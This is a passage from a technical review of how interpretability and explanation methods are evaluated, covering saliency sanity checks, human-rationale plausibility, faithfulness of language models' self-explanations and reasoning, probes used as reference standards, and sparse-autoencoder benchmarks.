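Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a heat map alone does not make one. Highlighting "dull" could mean that the prediction depends on the word, that the word is enough to produce the prediction, or that removing the word would change the output by a certain amount. Each test checks one such claim. On this view, researchers should justify a test by what people will use the explanation for, rather than look for a single correct test.

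They illustrate this with credit decisions. A US lender that refuses someone credit must state its "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these by Shapley value, measured against an applicant the model would approve. Shanklin and colleagues think the notice's purpose, which is to tell people where they fell short, supports comparison with someone just above the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo example used a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

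Even when the use of an explanation is known, it can be unclear how to rank the factors. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, so a notice with two reasons will list late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one separately would fix this case. But it would fail when an applicant has two factors that are each enough to trigger the same penalty, because changing only one would leave the penalty in place. Shanklin and colleagues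 leave open which ranking the notice should use.

### Are the tests just unreliable?

Ju and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers should not use these tests to compare attribution methods at all, because nobody can show that one way of altering the input is the faithful one. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who similarly found that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

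The idea that tests check different claims explains part of the evidence for this view, including HEDGE's win when the tester padded unimportant words and at least some of the disagreement between the two orders of removal. It also fits the linear model, where replacing a feature with 0 and adding noise to it test different claims and have different correct answers.

It explains the results from the hand-built network less well. Insertion's correlation of 0.42 with the truth may partly reflect the difference between how quickly the output recovers and which pixels the network counts. But the fall from 0.42 to 0.02 came from the network's responses to colours it was not designed for. A user who wants to know which pixels the network counts would be misled. Almost nobody wants to know what happens when these pixels take on such strange colours, even if the test measures that accurately.

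Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement may sometimes be part of the claim and sometimes a source of error. A practical way to tell which is to ask whether the user cares about the altered input. Replacing an applicant's credit use with that of someone the lender would approve usually produces a description of a possible applicant, and the real applicant may want to know how the change affects the decision. A grey square over a dog's ear is there only because the tester needed some value for the pixels, so its effect is much weaker evidence about the ear's role.

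A test need not be independent of the method if it checks the claim that matters to the user. In that case, an explanation found by searching for the best score, as Zhou and Shah did, directly answers the user's question. But its high score is not evidence for any broader claim, such as that the highlighted words show how the model reached its prediction.

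## Does an explanation that looks right to people reflect the model?

People also commonly judge an explanation by whether it highlights what a person would highlight, sometimes using a single example. Ju and colleagues describe how Murdoch and colleagues compared heat maps for a fragment of an online review, "used to be my favorite". Murdoch's method, contextual decomposition, marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, while leave-one-out and integrated gradients did not. Murdoch and colleagues counted this in favour of their method. A person would read the phrase that way, but the heat maps were supposed to show how the model processed it.

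Larger comparisons need human judgments that a program can score. The film-review dataset SST-2 tags each word's sentiment on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, and several papers evaluate attribution scores against these tags. In other datasets, annotators highlight a rationale, the part of a text that supports its label. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) gives the example of "great movie" in a positive review. DeYoung and colleagues built the ERASER benchmark from such rationales. They measure plausibility by agreement with the human rationale, and they measure faithfulness separately, by comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

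For images, the reference is often a box that someone drew around an object. In the "pointing game", a heat map succeeds if its highest score falls inside the box. The German research centre DFKI, which keeps an online catalogue of such metrics, notes that researchers often reuse boxes and outlines that annotators drew for another purpose. Those annotators marked where an object was, without being asked what a classifier would need to recognise it.

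### Assuming what the explanation should find out

According to DFKI, these comparisons assume that a model with accurate predictions uses the rationale that people intended. This is circular, because the evaluator wants to know which parts of the input the model relies on but starts by assuming that they are the parts a person would rely on. If the heat map and the annotation differ, the evaluator then treats the heat map as wrong.

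Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods Without Ground Truth*, argue that a rigorous study should not assume that a network makes inferences the way people do. A method might produce sensible-looking maps for a network that has learned something wrong. Instead of using human annotation, they grade heat maps against estimated Shapley values and by how similar different methods' maps are, but they concede that maps on which methods agree are not always right.

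Ju and colleagues call the assumption that human annotations are ground truth the first "logic trap", and ran an experiment to show that it can be false. They trained a BERT-based model on RACE, a multiple-choice reading-comprehension dataset, giving it the document, the question and the possible answers. It reached an accuracy of 65.7%. When they then replaced each question with an empty string, the model kept its original answer on 64.0% of the samples, and on most of these its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

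A person could rarely answer without knowing the question. Yet the model kept 68.4% of its correct answers without it, so it answered about 45% of all samples correctly both with and without the question. With four options, guessing would give 25%. The model may still have used the questions when it had them, because removing one input can have no effect when another is sufficient, as with $\min(a+b, 1)$. But the experiment shows that the model could reach correct answers in a way that most people can't. A faithful heat map might therefore highlight the document and the options and give little weight to the question, which would look wrong to an annotator.

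Evaluators sometimes try to make the assumption safer by using only samples that the model got right. Fan and colleagues recommend this, together with a minimum confidence, so that the model's errors do not count against the explanation. In the RACE experiment, however, the model kept only 55.4% of its wrong answers without the question. Restricting the evaluation to correct answers would have raised the share of samples on which the model did not need the question. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) similarly reports that language models' explanations of their answers to medical questions were often less faithful when the answer was correct than when it was wrong.

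### Convincing heat maps from random networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some popular heat maps looked convincing even when the network had learned nothing. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer until the whole network was random. At each stage they compared the new heat map with the original. They tested Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

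Randomizing the network's layers changed the maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method known for its sharp pictures, gave almost the same map however many layers were randomized. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, and the maps still correlated with the originals if the sign of each score was ignored. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image stays visible in the map even when the gradient is noise.

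Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training set with over 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heat maps. Someone who expects the bird in a photo to matter will see its outline and may take it as confirmation.

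Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had worked out why guided backpropagation behaves like this. Take one small patch $y$ of an image and a network with a single layer of filters $w_i$, each followed by a ReLU, with output weights $v_i$ for some class. The gradient with respect to the patch is

$$\sum_{i:\; w_i \cdot y > 0} v_i\, w_i .$$

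If the weights are random, $v_i$ is positive as often as negative, so the terms tend to cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the ReLU, which gives

$$\sum_{i:\; w_i \cdot y > 0} \max(v_i, 0)\, w_i .$$

These terms no longer cancel. The sum includes only filters that respond to the patch, so each points partly in the direction of $y$, and their components in other directions average out. With many filters, the total is roughly proportional to $y$. Guided backpropagation therefore approximately redraws the image, patch by patch, regardless of the class being explained.

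The proof covers networks with random weights, including deeper ones. Training changes the weights, so Nie and colleagues also tested a trained network, VGG-16, on a photograph of a cat. The plain gradient changed greatly from class to class, but guided backpropagation gave almost the same clear picture of the cat for randomly chosen classes as for the predicted one. A person asked to choose the better explanation of "cat" from these pictures would probably have chosen guided backpropagation.

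### Later criticism of the randomisation tests

A method can pass a randomisation test for bad reasons. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise gets nearly the best possible score. Such tests often measure the similarity of two maps with SSIM, an index that depends on their covariance, which is about zero for two unrelated patterns of noise. A program that ignored the network and printed new random pixels each time would therefore pass. Running it twice on the same network would reveal that its output is random, but this check would not catch gradients, which look much like noise in ReLU networks but are the same on every run.

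A method can also do badly on a randomisation test because it is faithful to the model. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output, whatever the layers above compute, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after someone randomises the upper layers. Binder and colleagues randomised individual layers of a ResNet-34, a network with connections that skip over layers, and found that its outputs for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. Since the model had changed less than the test assumes, its explanation should have changed less too.

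This defence does not cover the last stage of the test by Adebayo and colleagues, where every layer was random and the guided backpropagation map still looked the same. Binder and colleagues also report that guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients on a test that blurred parts of the image. But blurring the main object in a photograph usually lowers a classifier's output, so a method that only redraws the object could do well on that test.

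*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, and the trained network's map could still be correct. Yona and Greenfeld trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. On complete digits, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, so it passed the check.

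This result is compatible with the proof by Nie and colleagues, because training can leave a network with few filters that respond to some parts of an image, so guided backpropagation has less to redraw. The result also means that failing the test on ordinary photographs is not enough to rule out a method for every use. Passing is even weaker evidence, since both methods that Yona and Greenfeld tried passed their version of the test, and they conclude that it may be too easy to distinguish between existing methods. The experiments by Adebayo and colleagues are still a good reason to distrust visual appeal, because people could not have told from the pictures alone which maps depended on what the network had learned.

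### When a match with human judgment is evidence

Ju and colleagues still see some value in human annotations. Many attribution methods compute their scores from the model without using annotations, so if the scores match what people highlighted, the model's own processing is one possible reason. A mismatch is less informative, as the RACE experiment shows.

The concession needs a qualification because guided backpropagation, which also uses no annotations, can match them by redrawing the image. As with agreement between two methods, a match is evidence only if a faithful map would have been more likely to produce it than an unfaithful one. This is more likely to hold if there is independent reason to believe that the model uses the cue people highlighted, so that a faithful map would match, and if the method could have produced a map that did not match. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify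 Without Explaining* (2026) states the second condition more generally, as a requirement that a check be able to refute the explanation.

Both conditions hold in another experiment by Yona and Greenfeld. They placed two small photographs side by side, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class of the photograph from the first group. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The photograph from the second group carries no information about which of the five labels is correct, so the network must have used the photograph from the first group, though it could also have used the other one to work out which half to ignore.

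The maps could also have failed to match. With a random network, and with one that had not been trained on the pairs, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs. With the network trained on the pairs, both methods highlighted only the espresso. This is good evidence that the maps highlighted the right half of the image, but not evidence about details within that half, such as whether the network used the cup or the coffee.

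In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) describe experiments in which the conditions fail. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and, in one version, added a coloured square in the upper-left corner. The colour indicated the correct class for up to 95% of the training images. When they tested the trained network on images containing only the clothes or only the square, it was more accurate with the square. A faithful map for this network should highlight the square, so it would score badly against a human outline of the clothes, while a map that highlighted the clothes would score well and mislead the user.

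The second condition failed when they trained networks to produce maps that match the outlines. This technique, explanation-guided learning, adds a penalty during training for attribution that falls outside the human annotation. The penalty is meant to make the network use the right features of the input. But training optimizes for the match directly, so a match afterwards is only weak evidence that the network uses those features.

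Dembinsky and colleagues tested penalties of this kind using squares, backgrounds and colour casts that revealed the class. On average, the penalties raised the share of attribution inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points, but raised accuracy on images where these cues were random by at most 1.6 points, even though the researchers had chosen the penalty's strength by accuracy on those same images. Training the network on images with everything but the clothes removed raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points, but improved plausibility less.

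Faithfulness did not reliably follow either of these. In one setting with the coloured square, a combination of the techniques made the network more accurate, more reliant on the clothes and much more likely to produce maps that highlighted them, yet the maps did worse on a deletion-type test. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had increased the maps' emphasis on the clothes more than the network's reliance on them. Their test replaces pixels with average values, so it has the weaknesses of other deletion tests, but they reached the same overall conclusion when they added random noise instead.

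### Language models that explain themselves

People can ask a language model to name the words that led to its answer, or to explain the answer in its own sentences. These explanations are usually easy to read and often agree with human judgment. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the extracts three models chose correlated highly with human assessments, but were not guaranteed to describe the models' decision process fully or accurately.

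In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) measured plausibility and faithfulness on the same texts. They asked four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to classify a text and then quote the words that supported the answer. They compared these words with human rationales using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For English film reviews, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. For news articles that might describe forced labour, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, depending on the model and the warning sign. For claims about climate change, it was between 0.12 and 0.24, but kappa between the human annotators was only 0.36, so a high score was hardly possible.

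Brandl and Eberle measured faithfulness on the film reviews and news articles by masking the chosen words and recording how much the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative. The models' own choices did at least as well as the human rationales, especially for the first 10% of words. Two attribution methods, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation, were generally worse at finding the few most important words. They often gave high scores to a marker that opens the text, or to details such as the name of a news agency.

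But the comparison favoured the rationales. A rationale is an unordered set of words, so Brandl and Eberle searched for the order of masking that lowered the probability fastest, while the attribution methods had to use their own rankings. Masking the models' chosen words in random order had a weaker effect. The attribution scores may also be accurate, since a language model needs the opening marker to process the text, even though no person would call that marker a reason for the answer.

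Masking the words in the human rationales also had a strong effect, even though the annotators knew nothing about these models. A language model could therefore do well on this test by picking words that matter for the task, as a person would, without access to its own processing.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) applied four tests to medical explanations from commercial language models and found them often plausible but only weakly faithful. Masking steps of the reasoning may itself have affected some results. Members of the public rated all the models' explanations as about equally good. Physicians distinguished more between the models, but medical training helps someone judge whether an explanation is medically sound, which doesn't show whether it describes what the model did.

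Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentences a model relies on when it writes a later one. Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer. The researchers took such texts from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 school mathematics problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model generate a later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. They always took the model's most probable next word, so chance could not explain a difference. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) stresses that random variation is a problem for self-explanations in ordinary use, where the same model can respond differently to the same input.

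Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. In each question, they chose which of four earlier sentences would change a later sentence if deleted, and they could see what the later sentence would change to. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same option, that option was right only about 40% of the time.

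One example suggests that people may choose the wrong sentence for a reason other than misreading. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and an earlier one gives the same distance, but the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the earlier statement of the distance changes nothing, perhaps because the model can still get the number from the problem. Deleting the remark about steps changes the text that follows. A reader who picked the statement of the distance might have been right about where the 60 came from and wrong only about the effect of deleting it.

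## Can a probe serve as the standard for another method?

People who judge an explanation usually see only a model's input and output. A probe uses the model's activations, so it may seem a better standard. Researchers have used probes to score sparse autoencoders, to check activation verbalisers and to judge whether a language model's written reasoning matches what it computes. Whether these uses are justified depends on what we can infer from a probe's accuracy.

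### What high accuracy proves

To train a probe for sentiment, a researcher runs a network on film reviews labelled positive or negative and records the activation vector $h$ at one layer for each review. A linear probe calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to fit the labels, but leaves the network unchanged. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new reviews. The vector $w$ defines a direction, and the prediction depends only on how far $h$ extends along it.

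An accuracy of 92% shows that a linear classifier can usually recover the sentiment from this layer, but not that the network's later layers recover it too. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that the rest of the network never uses. The probe may also rely on something correlated with the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find.

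A problem with flexible probes is that they can learn almost any labels. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict these labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 60% on random labels, while a more flexible probe scores 98% and 95%. The second is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 3 points, compared with 37 for the first, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the activations.

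A selective probe can still detect information that the model ignores. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information and observes what happens to the model's behaviour. To remove a probe's direction $w$, one subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

After a probe's direction is removed, a new probe may find the property along another direction, so the procedure trains several probes in turn and removes the direction each one finds. If the model then does much worse at its task, it probably used the removed information, provided the procedure removed nothing else. If its performance doesn't change, the model may not use the information, or it may have another copy elsewhere. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites Elazar and colleagues' finding that a probe's accuracy for a property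 does not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

### Equally accurate probes with different directions

Joshi and colleagues also state formally what a probe leaves undetermined. For a property $c$ and a class $\mathcal{G}$ of permitted probes, high accuracy establishes only that

$$\exists\, g \in \mathcal{G} : \; P\big(g(h) = c\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon,$$

meaning that at least one probe is wrong no more often than $\epsilon$. Many probes may satisfy this, each with a different direction. To claim that the model uses the property, one needs a result about an intervention,

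$$p\big(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h_{\parallel c} := \tilde{h})\big) \ne p(y),$$

where $h_{\parallel c}$ is the part of $h$ along a candidate direction. In words, setting this part to a new value has to change the probabilities of the model's outputs $y$.

Suppose a layer has two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, which both equal 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. The model's output depends only on $h_1$. The table shows three probes and how removing each probe's direction affects the model on a positive review.

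| Probe direction | Accuracy | Activations after removal | Does the output lose the sentiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100% | (0, 1) | Yes |
| (0, 1) | 100% | (1, 0) | No |
| (1, 1) | 100% | (0, 0) | Yes |

Training usually penalizes large weights, which here gives the probe the direction (1, 1). Suppose a researcher grades other methods by the cosine similarity between their direction and the probe's. A method that finds the model's own direction, (1, 0), scores 0.71, the same as a method that returns (0, 1), which the model ignores. A method that returns the probe's mixture, (1, 1), scores 1. Amnesic probing would not expose the problem, because removing (1, 1) does change the output.

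Even two good probes may find different directions for the same concept. Joshi and colleagues note that a concept may occupy several dimensions, so that probes trained on different datasets each find a different part of it.

Papers do not always distinguish between these claims. Joshi and colleagues had a language model compare the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for each claim. The wording of about half the claims could imply more than the method had established. For example, some papers described a probing result with a verb that suggests a causal role. Joshi and colleagues add that such verbs may just be the field's convention.

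### A probe on a network with random weights

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, gave the language model BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. A simple probe predicted sentiment above chance on sentences it had not been trained on. Several principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, also correlated with sentiment at the usual threshold for significance. The title refers to a similar result from 2009, when neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the standard analysis ran a very large number of tests without correcting for how many there were.

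The comparison with the salmon is inexact because a dead fish receives no information about the photographs, while a random network does process the sentence. Random weights usually turn different words into different activations, so the average probably still reflects which words appeared, and a probe can learn that "awful" goes with negative reviews. In that case the activations do contain information about sentiment, but it would be a mistake to conclude that BERT had learned to represent it. Some of the correlations may also be due to chance, as in the scanner, because 100 unrelated components would produce about five significant results at this threshold.

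Here correlation and probing both linked the activations to sentiment, so anyone who checked one against the other would have found that they agreed. But they could hardly count as independent, because both used the same activations and labels.

A control task might not reveal the problem, because it changes only the labels. A probe could do well on real sentiment labels and badly on random ones even when the network's weights are random. Méloux and colleagues therefore use the same labels and test whether the result for the trained network exceeds the results for copies with random weights. In their probing experiments, this eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They call this test "a very low bar". Passing it shows that training made the property easier to recover, but not that the model uses it.

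### One classifier as both target and baseline

A probe's labels can also introduce circularity. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines probes that use a language model's activations to predict whether a request is harmful or a response is unsafe. Other language models act as judges and label the responses. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

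In one early comparison, the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3 supplied the labels and was also the baseline that the probe had to beat. It achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.00. This had to happen. If $s(x)$ is the classifier's score and an example counts as unsafe whenever $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$, then every unsafe example $x^+$ has a higher score than every safe example $x^-$:

$$s(x^+) > t \ge s(x^-), \quad \text{so} \quad P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big) = 1.$$

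The result would be the same if the classifier produced its scores at random. A probe could at best match Llama-Guard-3 in this comparison, because whenever the probe was right about a response that Llama-Guard-3 had misjudged, it would be counted as wrong.

Li and colleagues now remove a judge's own vote from the labels before scoring that judge. They acknowledge that the remaining judges may still share its errors.

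They describe other mistakes that made results look better than they were. A program meant to load pairs of contrasting texts returned placeholder strings instead, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the placeholder. In another analysis, someone had reversed the direction of a judge's scores. On data from Qwen3-8B, this gave the judge an AUROC of 0.150 and the probe an apparent lead of 0.818. After the correction, the judge scored 0.938 and the probe's lead was 0.030.

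Even without such errors, how much better a probe looks depends on the method it is compared with. In one scenario, the probes scored about 0.40 higher than a program that searches responses for 16 patterns typical of refusals. Compared with the best safety judge, the probe scored 0.018 higher at detecting harmful requests and 0.010 lower at predicting unsafe responses. Li and colleagues chose both the judge and the type of probe after seeing the results, so these small differences are only rough estimates.

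Harmful requests and unsafe responses also need separate probes. When a user asked Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, the model refused. A probe trained on requests gave a score of 0.998, and one trained on responses gave 0.069. Both were right, since the request was harmful and the response was safe. But someone who used the request probe as the standard for whether the model behaves safely would have marked a correct refusal as a failure.

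### Judging written reasoning with a probe

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses probes as the standard for a model's written reasoning. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels. One records whether an interpretability tool indicates that the model used a given strategy internally, and the other records whether the written reasoning shows that strategy. The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for "yes" and one for "no", and perfect agreement gives 1. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters scored between 0.448 and 0.759 on three tasks.

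How much these scores mean depends on how the researchers made the labels for training each probe.

| Task | What the training labels record | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with two steps | The answer to a question with one step | None |
| Questions with a misleading hint | Whether the hint raised the probability of the suggested answer by more than 0.1 | Adding the hint |
| Two-digit multiplication | Whether the final sum follows a change to a written intermediate result | Altering the intermediate result |

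The original problem with probes also arises in the two-step task. To name the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse, a model can first identify the spouse, Justin Bieber. The probe tests for his name in the activations at the last token of "Hailey Bieber", once in the question and once in the first step of the reasoning. For the model Gemma 2, 54.3% of responses named an intermediate person or thing that the probe had not detected. Hong and colleagues suggest that the model reached its answer by a shortcut. But the model wrote the name, so it must have computed it somewhere. The probe result shows only that the name was not easy to recover at the two places tested. Even a successful detection would not show that the answer depended on the name.

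The multiplication task is much better in this respect. The researchers prompt the model to use long multiplication. For 39 × 44, it writes the partial products 156 and 1,560 and then their sum, 1,716. The researchers change one partial product by up to 9, say from 156 to 159, and let the model write the sum again. If it writes 1,719, it has used the altered number, but if it still writes 1,716, they infer that it recalled the answer directly. They alter each partial product in turn and label the response as following the written steps if the sum reflects the change in at least one case. They then train the probe to predict this label from the activations just before the sum.

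This removes an important source of circularity. The label records the result of an experiment on the model, so it doesn't depend on another interpretability method or a person's reading of the text. It also reflects what the model uses. If a model had the partial products in its activations but ignored them, the experiment would normally reveal that.

The experiment is easier to interpret when the sum changes than when it doesn't. If the sum stays the same, a model that normally adds the written numbers might have detected that 159 is wrong and recalculated 156, or it might have two ways to reach the answer and need only one. Hong and colleagues also count as direct recall any response that doesn't exactly match the altered sum, which would include a model that added 159 and 1,560 incorrectly.

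The label for the text has a different weakness, which is that it measures whether the addition is correct more than what the text claims about the model's method. Every response follows the same prescribed format, and a response counts as showing the strategy if its partial products add up to its final answer. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote 558 and 4,340, which add up to 4,898, but gave the answer as 4,858. Hong and colleagues classify the response as unfaithful because the probe indicated that the model had used the written numbers, while the written sum was wrong. An ordinary addition error would look the same. This kind of mismatch was the most common one for Llama 3.1, at 26.2% of responses.

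An appendix indicates that the main multiplication scores come from the experiment itself, with no probe in between. For Qwen3-8B, both labels were "yes" in 58.4% of responses and both "no" in 10.2%. In 23.6% only the text had the strategy, and in 7.9% only the experiment found it. The F1 score for "yes" is therefore

$$\frac{2 \times 58.4}{2 \times 58.4 + 23.6 + 7.9} = 0.79.$$

The labels match in 68.6% of responses, but the average score is 0.59 because the score for "no", 0.39, pulls it down.

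The probe matters more in training, where Hong and colleagues reward models for reasoning that matches the probe's labels. They checked whether the probe detects that a model is following the steps or just that the answer is correct. On Qwen3-8B, the probe's average score was 0.585 for wrong answers that followed the written numbers and 0.340 for correct answers that did not, so it was not just detecting correctness. On Gemma 2, the scores were 0.595 and 0.496, a much smaller difference.

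Hong and colleagues also compared each standard with a second tool. Agreement was highest for hints, at 93% to 96%, but they acknowledge that the second tool there was essentially the label the probe had learned to predict. For multiplication, the second tool measured how much attention the model paid to the partial products. It agreed with the experiment in only 65% to 78% of cases, even though the researchers had used the experiment's labels to choose the attention heads and the threshold. On two-step questions, the probe and the tuned lens agreed in 86% to 92% of cases, mostly because both gave negative results. Two tools that each gave a positive result for a random 11% of questions would agree on about 80% by chance.

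Altering the partial products changed the output 29% of the time before training and 72% after, averaged across models, among responses whose labels had become more consistent. This group is a poor test of the improvement because the researchers selected it using labels based on nearly the same experiment, and selection alone would produce some of the rise. The rate rose less across the whole test set, but that rise is better evidence that the models had begun to rely more on what they wrote.

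### When is a probe a fair reference?

A probe can directly test a claim that concerns only what information the activations contain. Suppose a company says that a layer of its model holds no information about users' gender. A simple probe that predicts gender accurately for new users, and does badly on random labels, would refute this claim even if the model never uses the information, but a probe's failure would not prove the claim true.

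For a claim about what the model uses, the probe's labels should come from an experiment, as in the multiplication task. The probe then has the same role as a fast estimator of Shapley values. Researchers can compare it with the experiment on a sample and use it where repeating the experiment would cost too much. Hong and colleagues' probes were right on 83% to 91% of test cases, so even perfectly faithful reasoning would disagree with them fairly often. If a probe is right with probability $a$, and the label for the text is right with probability $q$, then with independent errors the two will agree at a rate of

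$$A = aq + (1 - a)(1 - q), \quad \text{which gives} \quad q = \frac{A - (1 - a)}{2a - 1}.$$

If a probe is right 85% of the time and agrees with the text 64% of the time, then the text is right 70% of the time. This correction fails if the probe and the text tend to be wrong on the same cases. For example, if both labels depend on how difficult a multiplication is, the text will seem more faithful than it is.

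The probe has to be compared with the experiment on the kind of data where it will be used. Hong and colleagues' hint probe for Qwen3-8B had an average F1 score of 0.920 on short answers, but only 0.775 when the model wrote out long reasoning first. Retraining raised this to 0.894. Li and colleagues found that item numbers in some of their prompts correlated with the labels, and that the same requests appeared in both the training and test data. They fixed the numbering, kept each request in only one of the two sets and trained new probes. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe that used only the prompt still predicted the judges' verdict on the response with an AUROC of 0.983, and 0.973 among harmful requests alone. So the probe's success did not depend on those two flaws, although it was still measured against the judges' opinion.

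A model trained to satisfy a probe also needs a new experiment, because training may have changed the activations the probe uses without changing how the model reaches its answer.

Comparing another method's predictions with the probe's is also fairer than comparing their directions, since many directions can give the same predictions. If the claim is about the direction itself, researchers have to intervene, and here too similar methods tend to agree. Li and colleagues measured the effect of interventions on each prompt in three ways. Steering along a probe's direction correlated at 0.44 to 0.80 with distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by swapping activations between inputs. Both are linear interventions on a single direction. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing activations, correlated at −0.20 to 0.05 with the other two. An intervention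 is most useful when the candidate directions predict different results. In the example with two activations, changing $h_2$ alone would show that the model ignores it, which comparing the probes' accuracy could not show.

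## Do the usual scores for sparse autoencoders track their quality?

Researchers train a probe on labels for a property they have already named, such as sentiment, but they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without labels, so they have no list of the directions it should have found. The SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. If the network represents "French text" as a direction, ideally one latent is active exactly when the text is French, and its decoder direction matches the one the network uses.

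Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, which does not guarantee that the SAE is good. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per input, without explaining anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a less extreme version of the problem. They made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some of which they used much more often than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth recovered 43%, mainly the most common ones.

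### How SAEBench scores an SAE

Karvonen and colleagues argue that, without an ideal score, it is best to use a range of scores. Their benchmark has eight. The five in the table are meant to show whether the latents are meaningful, as well as whether the reconstruction is accurate.

| Score | What the evaluator does | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Trains a probe for a concept on only the few most relevant latents | The probe's accuracy |
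| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Zeroes the latents for an unwanted cue | How much a biased probe improves |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zeroes the latents for one class | Damage to that class's probe compared with the others |
| Automated interpretability | Has a language model label a latent and predict when it is active | How often the predictions are right |
| RAVEL | Copies latents from one word to another | The network's own answers |

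SCR starts with a probe for a person's profession, trained on data in which profession and gender always go together, so the probe can rely on either. The evaluator zeroes the $N$ latents most associated with gender and tests the probe on people for whom gender and profession are unrelated. The score is

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

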